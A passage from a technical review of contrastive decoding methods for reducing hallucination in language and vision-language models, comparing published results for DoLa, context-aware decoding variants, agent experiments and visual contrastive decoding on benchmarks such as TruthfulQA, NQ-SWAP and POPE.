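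The choice of layer also varies less than DoLa's design suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues found that DoLa always chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when choosing from the upper half and layer 0 when choosing from the lower half. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa chose layer 16 for over 80% of TruthfulQA tokens in the original LLaMA-7B.

### Multiple-choice results

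Tests of DoLa on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions disagree. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer outranks every false one, and MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability. The table gives each score with ordinary scoring, then with DoLa:

| Model | Tested by | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Chuang and colleagues | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | Chuang and colleagues | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
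| Llama 2 7B Chat | Guo and colleagues | 37.6 → 33.0 | 54.6 → 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sakai and colleagues | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yu and colleagues | 38.6 → 38.7 | 58.6 → 56.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Sakai and colleagues | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yu and colleagues | 47.1 → 44.3 | 65.1 → 63.6 |

The base models gained on both measures, while none of the three models trained to follow instructions gained noticeably on MC1. The two groups tested different versions, so Sakai and colleagues' results for newer models don't directly contradict Yu and colleagues'.

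The large gains in MC2 come partly from how Chuang and colleagues calculated the score. They left out DoLa's final softmax on this test because results were better without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 52.2 rather than 63.8, which halves the gain. MC2 can rise without any change in how the model ranks the answers. If a true answer has 60% of the probability and a false one has 40%, doubling their log-scores raises the true answer's share to 69%.

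The plausibility constraint may explain some of the remaining improvement. In these tests, a token that failed the constraint received a score of −1000, so an answer with one such token scored far below an answer with none. With a nearly flat reference, this penalty would be the main difference from ordinary scoring. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakai and colleagues obtained an MC1 of 35.5 or 35.6 with DoLa and with all three attention rules, which would make sense if the choice of layer hardly mattered. Applying the constraint without any contrast would show how much of the improvement it causes.

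The attention rules made more difference on LLaMA-7B. Choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8, although MC1 fell from 34.6 to 33.4. PruneCD raised MC1 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 38.6 to 42.8, but this test favors PruneCD because the layers it skips were chosen using the same benchmark. ICD and DHI, which both need a second, specially trained model, reached 40.5 and 41.9 on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 37.6 for greedy decoding.

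Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, compared DoLa and SLED on two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. SLED raised MC1 by 0.5 to 1.3 points. But on the expert part of FACTOR, where a model must pick the factually correct continuation of a passage, SLED lost 3 to 11 points and DoLa lost 11 to 23. *LayerCake* proposes a competing method, so the experimenters may not have found the best settings for these two baselines. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reports that SLED's code had to be updated for newer models, with help from SLED's developers.

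On the Wikipedia and news parts of FACTOR, DoLa raised the scores of most of the models that Sakai and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, rose from 63.9% to 67.4% on the Wikipedia part. But Gemma 2 2B fell from 67.7% to 46.5% on the news part, and all three attention rules lowered its score too.

### Free generation and abstention

Contrast can also change how often a model abstains when it writes its own answers. Chuang and colleagues prompted the LLaMA models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. The risk column below is an estimate based on the assumption that the automatic judge counted every such reply as true.

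| Model and decoding | True | True and informative | "I have no comment" | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, greedy | 30.4% | 26.9% | 2.9% | 72% |
| 7B, DoLa | 42.1% | 40.8% | 0.6% | 58% |
| 33B, greedy | 62.5% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 61% |
| 33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% | 47% |
| 33B, contrast with 7B | 81.5% | 36.7% | 62.7% | 50% |
| 65B, greedy | 50.2% | 34.8% | 19.1% | 62% |
| 65B, DoLa | 54.3% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 48% |
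| 65B, contrast with 7B | 75.0% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 45% |

DoLa lowered the estimated risk by 13 or 14 points in each model while raising coverage, so it improved the trade-off between the two. The models also abstained less. In the 33B model, this raised the share of false answers from 37.5% to 43.6%, because many of the new answers were wrong. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model replied "I have no comment" with greedy decoding, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

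Contrast with the 7B model had the opposite effect on abstention. The commit-abstain margin, the log-ratio between the best answering token and the best abstaining token, helps explain why. For any answering token and any abstaining token that both pass the constraint, a contrast with $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$\Delta_{\text{contrast}} = \Delta_{\text{full}} - \Delta_{\text{reference}}$$

Suppose the full model assigns a 70% probability to answering and 30% to abstaining, a margin of 0.85. If the reference assigns 90% and 10%, its margin is 2.20, so the contrastive margin is −1.35 and the model abstains. If the reference instead assigns 30% and 70%, the contrastive margin is 1.69, and the model favors answering more strongly than it did without contrast. Contrast therefore exaggerates the difference in how strongly the two predictions favor abstaining, regardless of whether the model can answer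 correctly.

LLaMA-7B almost never abstained, so subtracting it pushed the larger models toward abstention. Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect when they tested Llama 2 chat models on FActScore biographies. The 70B model responded to 50.5% of the prompts and the 7B model to 37.5%. Subtracting the 7B model, which responded less often, from the 70B model raised the response rate to 62.2% and lowered the share of supported statements from 64.4% to 60.3%.

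DHI gave better results on the same test. Compared with greedy decoding on the 7B chat model, it raised the response rate from 37.5% to 41.2% and the share of supported statements from 63.8% to 68.1%. The biographies also contained more statements. Together, these figures imply that supported statements per biography rose from 29 to 34, while unsupported ones fell slightly, from 16.5 to 15.9. With ICD, 66.3% of statements were supported and the response rate was 36.1%. DoLa lowered the share of supported statements to 61.3%.

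On newer models, Yu and colleagues found that DoLa made answers more informative but usually less truthful. The table gives the true and informative shares of TruthfulQA answers:

| Model | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.9% / 42.0% | 79.1% / 66.5% | 92.8% / 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 84.8% / 44.7% | 72.0% / 74.2% | 91.4% / 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 73.4% / 51.3% | 57.3% / 89.2% | 66.5% / 87.5% |
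| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.2% / 76.5% | 78.1% / 91.1% | 85.1% / 90.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, DoLa nearly doubled the share of false answers, from 11% to 21%. Assuming all uninformative answers were counted as true, the share of informative answers that were false rose from about 27% to 31%. By the same estimate, this share rose by about 4 points in the 3B model but fell by about 4 points in both the 1B model and Mistral. DoLa made all four models answer more often, but it did not consistently make their answers more reliable.

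A nearly flat reference seems too weak to cause changes this large. Some of the changes may come from near-ties at the first token, which can decide whether the model answers or abstains. The repetition penalty is another possible cause. The prompt contains the words "I have no comment", so if the penalty counts words in the prompt, it makes that reply less likely. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would test this.

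Yu and colleagues report that PruneCD often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why. The judges counted such replies as both true and informative, so its high scores include questions it didn't answer, and some of its gain comes from explaining its abstentions better. On short factual questions, exact matches rose only from 67.0% to 67.5% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.6% on Natural Questions. PruneCD helped more with school mathematics, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 77.2% to 81.4%.

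Other groups also found that DoLa could reduce performance. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) cites a result from *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) in which DoLa lowered Mistral 7B's combined truth and informativeness score from 53.8% to 42.9%. But Yu and colleagues found that DoLa raised the combined score of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B from 59.8% to 71.2%. A poster by Chuang and colleagues describes DoLa as generalizable to new models, but it predates PruneCD and so does not address the flat predictions.

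### Growth can be a growing mistake

DoLa assumes that a token whose probability grows across the layers is more likely to be true. In the worked example, it selects B because B's probability grew from 0.05 to 0.35. This corrects an error if B is the correct name, but if A is correct and B is a popular misconception that the later layers retrieve, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The probabilities don't distinguish these cases. Chuang and colleagues accept that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that the model learned in training.

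Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) object in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* that such methods often assume the final layer is the most reliable. Ranade tested this assumption by tracking the scores of prepared answers through every layer. On one TruthfulQA question, the true answer scored highest at every layer of Qwen3 14B except the last, where a false answer, "21 years old", overtook it. DoLa would have favored the false answer in such a case because that answer's score rose at the end.

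Ranade's TRACE method chooses a correction based on how the scores change across layers. With one group of settings, it raised the MC1 score for all 15 models on all three benchmarks, by 12.3 points on average. TRACE only ranks prepared answers, so the result does not show that it would reduce guessing in free generation.

Some of TRACE's gains may also come from wording rather than knowledge. For six of the models, when there are two candidates and the final layer is unsure, TRACE ranks them by the prediction at layer 0. The model has not yet combined the words of the question at that layer, so the prediction depends only on the token just before it. If this ranking beats the final layer, the test answers probably contain superficial clues to which one is correct. One of Ranade's examples also seems to be mislabeled. It treats "yes" as the truthful answer to whether a gin and tonic and a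 Paloma are both based on tequila, but a gin and tonic is made with gin.

The choice of reference can change many answers without making the model much more accurate. On LLaMA-33B, Sakai and colleagues compared DoLa with the rule that chooses the layer with the most widely spread attention. On 198 of 817 questions, one method was right and the other was wrong. DoLa was right on 111 of these and the attention rule on 87, so their overall accuracy differed by only 3 percentage points.

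### When no candidate is supported

If the model lacks a fact, contrast can only replace one guess with another. Suppose a model has no information about the month of someone's birth and, for simplicity, only four months are possible:

| Month | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Probability after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 67% |
| June | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 13% |
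| September | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 11% |
| December | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 8% |

All four months pass the plausibility constraint, and contrast selects March because the early layer gave it the lowest probability. The chance of being right is still one in four. The original distribution correctly favored none of the months, but contrast raises March to 67%. A system that used the new probability as a measure of confidence and withheld answers below 50% would output this guess, though it would have withheld it under the original probabilities.

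## Contrasting predictions with and without the source text

Many systems give a language model a document and ask it to answer from that text. The user may supply the document, or a search tool may find it, as in retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still use what it learned in training to fill gaps in the document or override it. To reduce this reliance on training, a system can compute each next-token distribution twice, with and without the document, and favor the tokens that the document makes more probable.

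### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced this method as context-aware decoding (CAD). It is contrastive decoding with the same model as its own reference, run without the document. If $p_{\text{doc}}(w)$ and $p_{\text{mem}}(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ with and without the document, the new probability is

$$q(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{doc}}(w)\left(\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(w)}{p_{\text{mem}}(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

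where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for documents that contradict the model's memory.

In their example, the question is how many World Cups Argentina has won, and the document lists victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA still answered "Two", in part because its training text was out of date. With made-up probabilities and $\alpha = 1$, CAD corrects the answer:

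| Answer | Without document | With document | $p_{\text{doc}}^2/p_{\text{mem}}$ | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.155 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.795 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The main test for such conflicts is NQ-SWAP, which pairs questions with supporting documents in which a random name has replaced the correct one. The substituted name counts as the right answer. CAD raised LLaMA 30B's score on this test from 9.6% with greedy decoding to 37.7%. With the original documents, it raised the score from 23.8% to 34.0%.

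Newer models use documents better, and CAD can make their answers worse. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found that CAD raised Llama 3 70B's score on NQ-SWAP from 55.7% to 81.3% but lowered it on the original questions from 44.1% to 34.1%. This may be because CAD's formula has no plausibility constraint. Suppose the document and the model's memory agree, and the right token has a probability of 0.8 both with and without the document. A stray token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with the document would score 0.01²/0.0001 = 1, which is higher than the right token's 0.8.

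For summaries, Shi and colleagues compared CAD with random sampling rather than greedy decoding, which makes their gains hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, using Llama 3 70B. CAD scored slightly lower on factual consistency for two sets of news articles, CNN/DM (91.0 against 91.4) and XSum (84.3 against 85.3), but higher on TofuEval, which tests topic-focused summaries of meetings (83.9 against 76.7).

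Staying close to the document can also make text duller. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat in conversations based on supplied facts. Compared with greedy decoding, CAD raised a faithfulness score from 86.9 to 90.4 but lowered coherence from 57.3 to 52.8 and creativity from 30.0 to 21.7. Beam search reached a faithfulness of 89.3 without lowering coherence.

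### Varying the strength of the contrast

AdaCAD sets $\alpha$ separately for each token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is at most 1 when measured in bits:

$$\alpha_t = \text{JSD}(p_{\text{mem}},\, p_{\text{doc}})$$

When the document barely changes the model's predictions, the contrast almost disappears. In the World Cup example, the divergence is only 0.095, and the answer stays "Two", with 46% against 44% for "Three". An $\alpha$ above 0.12 would have reversed the order. For long texts, Wang and colleagues keep $\alpha$ at 0.3 or higher because the divergence tends to be low at the start.

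Entropy-constrained decoding (COIECD) instead sorts tokens into two groups. As *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) presents the test, a token does not count as a conflict if

$$\left|\,-\log p_{\text{doc}}(w) - H(p_{\text{mem}})\,\right| < \gamma$$

where $H(p_{\text{mem}})$ is the entropy of the prediction without the document and $\gamma$ is a fixed limit. The method then scores the two groups by different formulas. In the World Cup example, with natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.64. The difference is 0.05 for "Two" and 0.28 for "Three", so with a limit of 0.25 only "Three" and the improbable "Four" would count as conflicts.

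CoCoA, the method that Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, propose, blends the two predictions:

$$q(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{doc}}(w)^{\lambda_t}\; p_{\text{mem}}(w)^{1-\lambda_t}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le 1$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on how far the predictions with and without the document diverge, how much the document reduces entropy, and how far the top token leads the second in the prediction with the document.

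To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues built a second set of documents that agree with the model's memory. They asked Llama 3 70B 500 questions and inserted its own answers into the documents. The table gives the share of answers that match the document, with the CoCoA results from Khandelwal and colleagues:

| Decoding rule | Document contradicts memory | Document agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
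| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| Entropy-constrained | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| CoCoA | 80.8% | 86.6% |

AdaCAD avoids most of CAD's losses but gives up much of its gain. Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD beats greedy decoding by an average of 2.4 points across four models and six question sets. Nearly all of this comes from NQ-SWAP, where the average gain is about 13 points, compared with about 0.2 points on the other five sets. With Llama 3 8B, the averages on those five sets were 62.9% for greedy decoding, 62.6% for AdaCAD and 59.2% for CAD with a strength tuned to each set. AdaCAD helped more with summaries. With Llama 3 70B, it raised factual consistency from 91.4 to 95.0 on CNN/DM and from 76.7 to 85.1 on TofuEval.

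Entropy-constrained decoding did worse than greedy decoding on both kinds of document. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), which introduced the method, concludes that it performs consistently well with or without conflicts. The figures in the table come from a competing paper that used the method's recommended settings for every model. Results also varied by model. With Llama 2 13B, the method averaged 59.0% over the six question sets, equal to AdaCAD and above greedy decoding at 56.3%.

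CoCoA's results look best, but its published formulas do not explain them. With $\lambda_t = 1$ the blend is ordinary decoding with the document, and any lower value gives more weight to memory. No allowed value would make "Three" the top answer in the World Cup example. The formula for the weight also contradicts the description that accompanies it. With $s_t$ for the conflict score (between 0 and 1), $m_t$ for the top token's lead and $z$ for a fixed setting above 1, it simplifies to

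$$\lambda_t = \frac{m_t^{\,z}\,(1-s_t)}{m_t^{\,z}\,(1-s_t) + s_t}$$

In the formulas, a larger conflict lowers the weight on the document, but Khandelwal and colleagues describe the weight as rising. Their released code may differ from the formulas. Tao and Agrawal later tested CoCoA on three instruction-tuned models in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and found much smaller gains on NQ-SWAP, of about 2, 12 and 1 points over ordinary decoding with the document.

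### Other ways to build the second prediction

DeCoRe (Decoding by Contrasting Retrieval Heads) keeps the document in both runs but weakens the model's ability to copy from it in one. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some, called retrieval heads, specialize in extracting information from the supplied text. DeCoRe runs the model once normally and once with these heads masked, then favors tokens that are more probable in the normal run than in the masked one. It sets the strength of this contrast using the entropy of the next-token distribution. If masking makes "Three" less probable in the World Cup example, the contrast raises its probability.

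Masking the model's access to the document avoids the need for a second prompt that leaves it out, which is convenient when the source text is spread through a long conversation. But the masked model may also lose some ordinary language ability, a problem Huang notes for weakened references in general. If so, the contrast raises the scores of some tokens for reasons unrelated to the document.

Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested DeCoRe on questions that require facts from several documents, with one retrieved paragraph per question. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On HotpotQA, DeCoRe raised Llama 3 8B's score from 39.5 with standard decoding to 40.0 but lowered Qwen2 7B's from 27.0 to 23.3.

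Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, remove the question instead of the document. Their second prediction, $p_{\text{ret}}$, uses only the retrieved documents and the answer so far, and the method combines it with the usual prediction $p_{\text{full}}$ rather than subtracting it:

$$q(w) \;\propto\; p_{\text{full}}(w)^{1-\eta_t}\; p_{\text{ret}}(w)^{\eta_t}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{\rho_t}{1+\rho_t}$$

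The strength $\rho_t$ is a fixed maximum multiplied by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions and by a trust score based on the search tool's relevance ratings for the documents. In one biography, $\eta_t$ was 0.08 for the word "was" and 0.66 for the birth year "1947". This method is less prone than CAD to promote stray tokens because a token needs reasonable support in both predictions to score well.

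With Llama 3 8B Instruct, Grounded Decoding compares with standard decoding from the same documents as follows:

| Measure | Standard | CAD | Grounded Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, exact matches | 41.2% | 42.1% | 47.6% |
| Natural Questions, evidence support rate | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.8% |
| Supported statements in biographies (FActScore) | 71.2% | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| Time per token | 12.5 ms | 24.1 ms | 25.0 ms |

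The biographies averaged 23.4 statements instead of 24.5, which implies that supported statements rose from 17.4 to 19.8 while unsupported ones fell from 7.1 to 3.6, so shorter output doesn't fully explain the improvement. When Shihab and colleagues replaced the document-only prediction with one based only on the question, FActScore fell to 76.5%, so much of the gain comes from including the documents in the second prediction. All these results come from a single model. The second prediction also becomes ambiguous when the documents describe several people, because without the question nothing indicates which one the answer is about.

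### When the document is wrong

All of these methods can make a false answer more likely if the document contains an error. Suppose a museum opened in 1962, but a typo in the document gives the year as 1926. The model gives 1962 a probability of 80% and 1926 a probability of 10% without the document, and 50% and 40% with it. These are the same numbers as in the World Cup example, so CAD again raises the probability of the document's answer, 1926, to about 80%. The model's answer then matches the document but is false, whereas greedy decoding would have given the right year.

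Huang raises the same objection, that the token whose probability falls most when the passage is removed may be the passage's wrong date. NQ-SWAP tests this situation directly but scores the false answer as correct. CAD's rise from 51.6% to 79.6% there means that many more answers repeat the passage's error, which helps someone who wants to know what a contract states but misleads someone who wants to know a fact about the world.

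The two examples have identical probabilities, so any rule that uses only these two predictions, even one that varies the strength, will get either the World Cup answer or the museum answer right and the other wrong. Telling the examples apart requires information about the document itself, such as its date or the reliability of its publisher. The trust score in Grounded Decoding measures relevance rather than accuracy, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method may faithfully reproduce incorrect content.

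### When the document omits the answer

If a document had no effect on the model's predictions, CAD would have no effect either, as Shi and colleagues point out. But a document that lacks the answer often contains something that resembles one. Suppose a user asks for an obscure person's birthday and supplies an article that gives only the date of the person's wedding. The probabilities might be:

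| Response | Without article | With article | After CAD | After AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.006 | 0.381 |
| The wedding date | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.994 | 0.566 |
| All other dates together | 0.299 | 0.100 | below 0.001 | 0.053 |

Given the article, the model abstains under greedy decoding. Under CAD, it answers with the wedding date, because that date is 300 times as probable with the article as without it. AdaCAD applies a weaker contrast but still ranks the date first.

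CAD can also strengthen abstention, as contrasting with other reference predictions can. This happens when the model would usually guess without the document but leans toward "I don't know" after reading it.

CAD can lead a model to respond with unrelated details even when the document contains the answer. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B how many steps the CN Tower has, the model with CAD replied that a man had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds.

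Tao and Agrawal tested passages that leave out the answer but mention something similar, such as a nearby year. In one example, the question is when the United States and China normalized relations (January 1, 1979), and the passage mentions only an announcement in 1978. The model gave the right date without the passage but answered 1978 with it under CAD, AdaCAD, CoCoA and ordinary decoding, so the passage alone was enough to cause this error.

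Across the whole set, contrast usually added to the damage. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct, with the passage in the prompt:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3% | 32.5% | 48.5% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.8% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 52.8% | 41.0% | 53.2% | 40.5% |

Exact-match scores also fell with CAD in all three models. CoCoA's exact-match scores are unreliable because the paper gives the score with the 70B model as 16.8% in one place and 30.0% in another.

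This test measured accuracy, not abstention. The prompt told the models to reply with just the fact or name, which left little room for "I don't know". The results therefore show that contrast makes models answer correctly less often when the passage lacks the answer, but not how often it would turn an abstention into a wrong answer, as in the wedding example. (One later method adds an abstaining prediction to the blend.)

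Tao and Agrawal's own method, NWCAD, mostly chooses between the two predictions instead of contrasting them. At each token it follows these rules in order:

1. If the predictions are similar (a divergence of at most 0.3) and the top token without the document leads the second by at least 0.3, use the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the document leads by at least 0.05, use the prediction with the document.
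3. Otherwise, use CoCoA.

On the same passages, NWCAD scored 52.2%, 62.2% and 55.8%, 1 to 4 points above ordinary decoding. It used CoCoA for less than 2% of tokens, and in a smaller test, replacing CoCoA with ordinary decoding hardly changed the results. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from choosing a source rather than from contrast.

The first rule would correctly keep the model's remembered answer in the museum example, but it would also wrongly keep it in the World Cup example. A stronger preference for memory makes the second kind of error more common. When Tao and Agrawal raised the divergence limit from 0.3 to 0.5 in a version with only the first rule, the model kept 94% of its correct answers despite misleading passages, up from 88%. But accuracy on questions it could answer only with the passage fell from 83% to 45%.

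### Agents that answer multi-step questions

When an agent misreads one passage, every later step can go wrong. Murphy and colleagues tested CAD, DoLa and DeCoRe in agents that use ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between writing a thought, calling a search tool and reading the result. One question asked for the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal. According to the retrieved passage, the grandfather was the father of a man named Ansegisel. With standard decoding, the agent mistook Ansegisel for the grandfather and stopped searching, while with CAD it went on to search for Ansegisel's father.

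They ran 500 questions from each of three sets. The F1 scores were:

| Model and question set | Standard | CAD | DoLa | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, HotpotQA | 19.5 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.1 | 51.8 | 42.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, MuSiQue | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 34.7 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.6 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 |
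| Llama 3 8B, MuSiQue | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 12.2 |

Murphy and colleagues emphasize that at least one of the three methods beat standard decoding in every row. That result compares standard decoding with the best of three alternatives, and no single method won consistently. With Llama, the best method gained at most 1 point, and CAD lowered the score on all three sets.

Qwen's larger gains may have little to do with faithfulness. The agent often broke the required format, and the experimenters stopped the run when it did. On HotpotQA, CAD raised the share of runs that reached a final answer from 47.9% to 74.5%. If unfinished runs scored zero, finished runs averaged an F1 of about 41 with standard decoding and 38 with CAD, so the whole gain could come from finishing more often. CAD also did not help the agent find better documents. The retrieved text contained the correct answer for 44.3%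 of the questions with standard decoding and 43.0% with CAD.

When a single search replaced the agent, the retrieved paragraph contained the answer for only 27.8%, 19.0% and 8.2% of questions in the three sets. With these paragraphs, CAD lowered Llama's scores by 1.7, 6.0 and 1.6 points. Murphy and colleagues conclude that following a text more closely cannot improve accuracy, and may reduce it, when the text lacks the answer.

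## Contrastive decoding for images: a test of whether the mechanism works

A language model that accepts pictures can name objects that are not in them, such as a fork in a painting of a dog on a chair. Researchers call this object hallucination. A popular remedy is contrastive decoding, which compares the model's prediction with a reference prediction made from a degraded input. Pictures make it possible to test whether the method works for the reason its developers give, because people can list the objects in each picture beforehand and a program can check every answer against the list.

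Most of these tests use MSCOCO, a photo collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. The POPE benchmark consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which concern absent objects. Its hardest version, called adversarial, uses absent objects that often appear in photos with the objects shown. For captions, the CHAIR measure gives the share that mention at least one absent object, but it misses objects outside the 80 categories.

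### What each method corrupts

The three best-known methods apply the contrast to the logits, usually with $\alpha = 1$ and a plausibility constraint of 0.1:

$$z_{\text{contrast}}(w) = z(w) + \alpha\,\big[z(w) - z_{\text{ref}}(w)\big]$$

The methods differ in how they obtain the reference logits $z_{\text{ref}}$. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds random noise to the picture. Instruction contrastive decoding, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), keeps the picture and adds a misleading role to the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector". (It shares the abbreviation ICD with induce-then-contrast decoding, an unrelated method.)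 *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), or SID, changes neither the picture nor the prompt. After an early layer, it discards most of the image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides the picture, and keeps only those that received the least attention.

*MAD* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such methods. Degrading the picture should lower the score of a token that the picture supports, but not the score of a hallucinated token, which comes from language patterns. As Leng and colleagues added noise to a photo of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model favored the usual banana colors, yellow and green.

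Suppose a beach photo shows an umbrella but no surfboard, and the model gives these logits:

| Candidate | Intact picture | Degraded picture | Difference | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (present) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Surfboard (absent) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Contrast corrects the error here because the difference is larger for the umbrella than for the surfboard. If the noise had lowered the surfboard's logit to 0, its score after contrast would be 6, and the error would be harder to reverse. The method therefore helps only if degrading the image lowers the logits of present objects more than those of absent ones.

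### The original gains

On POPE, Leng and colleagues found that VCD raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points. With LLaVA-1.5 and randomly chosen absent objects, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. With another model, InstructBLIP, instruction contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 80.7% to 86.4%, compared with 84.5% for VCD. But the baseline in these comparisons was random sampling.

An appendix to the VCD paper reports that LLaVA, using greedy decoding, answered 87.1% of the questions correctly without contrast and 88.5% with it. The gain shrinks to 1.4 points, and the other reported figures imply that it came with more hallucination. Out of 1,500 questions about absent objects, the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 31 without contrast and about 114 with it. Accuracy rose only because the model also recognized about 124 more of the objects that were present.

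Results in the appendix also suggest that the constraint mattered more than the contrast. On the perception part of MME, a broader test, the score stayed between 1,312 and 1,341 as the contrast strength varied from 0.25 to 1. Tightening the constraint from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score from 1,341 to 1,474. In a later study by Yin and colleagues, greedy decoding without contrast scored 1,475.

### A push toward "yes"

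That study, Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argues that the POPE gains have two causes unrelated to hallucination. One is a general push toward "yes". Noise hides objects, so the model answers "no" more often when it sees the degraded picture, and subtracting that prediction favors "yes". Whether this helps depends on how often the model already says "yes", since half of the correct answers are "yes". With LLaVA-1.5 7B and greedy decoding, the results were:

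| Questions | Accuracy, without → with VCD | "Yes" answers, without → with VCD |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% → 78.0% | 54.0% → 63.3% |

To check this explanation, Yin and colleagues switched the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. Accuracy on the first set rose to 89.6%, above VCD's result, although this rule uses no contrast.

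The other cause is the plausibility constraint. When asked about a cell phone that was not in the picture, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so random sampling gets the answer wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes any token whose probability is below a tenth of the top token's, which here is 9.12%. This removes "yes", so the model always answers this question correctly.

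Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain over random sampling to this constraint, but only some of their results support this. On GQA's adversarial questions, accuracy was 75.1% with sampling, 76.3% with the constraint alone and 76.4% with VCD. But on the random MSCOCO questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while VCD raised it to 87.8%. The push toward "yes" helps on those questions and probably supplied much of the remaining gain. In a captioning test that used greedy decoding throughout, VCD increased the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

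### Does the correction target hallucinated answers?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested the mechanism directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They ran LLaVA-1.5 7B on 9,000 POPE questions, with and without each corruption, and recorded how far the contrast moved the logit of "yes" relative to "no". They then looked only at questions the model had answered "yes". The object was absent in about 260 of these and present in 3,453. A useful correction would push the model away from "yes" when the object was absent and have no effect when it was present.

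The AUC in the table is the probability that a method pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated answer further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A positive shift favors "yes".

| Method | AUC | Mean shift, object absent | Mean shift, object present |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

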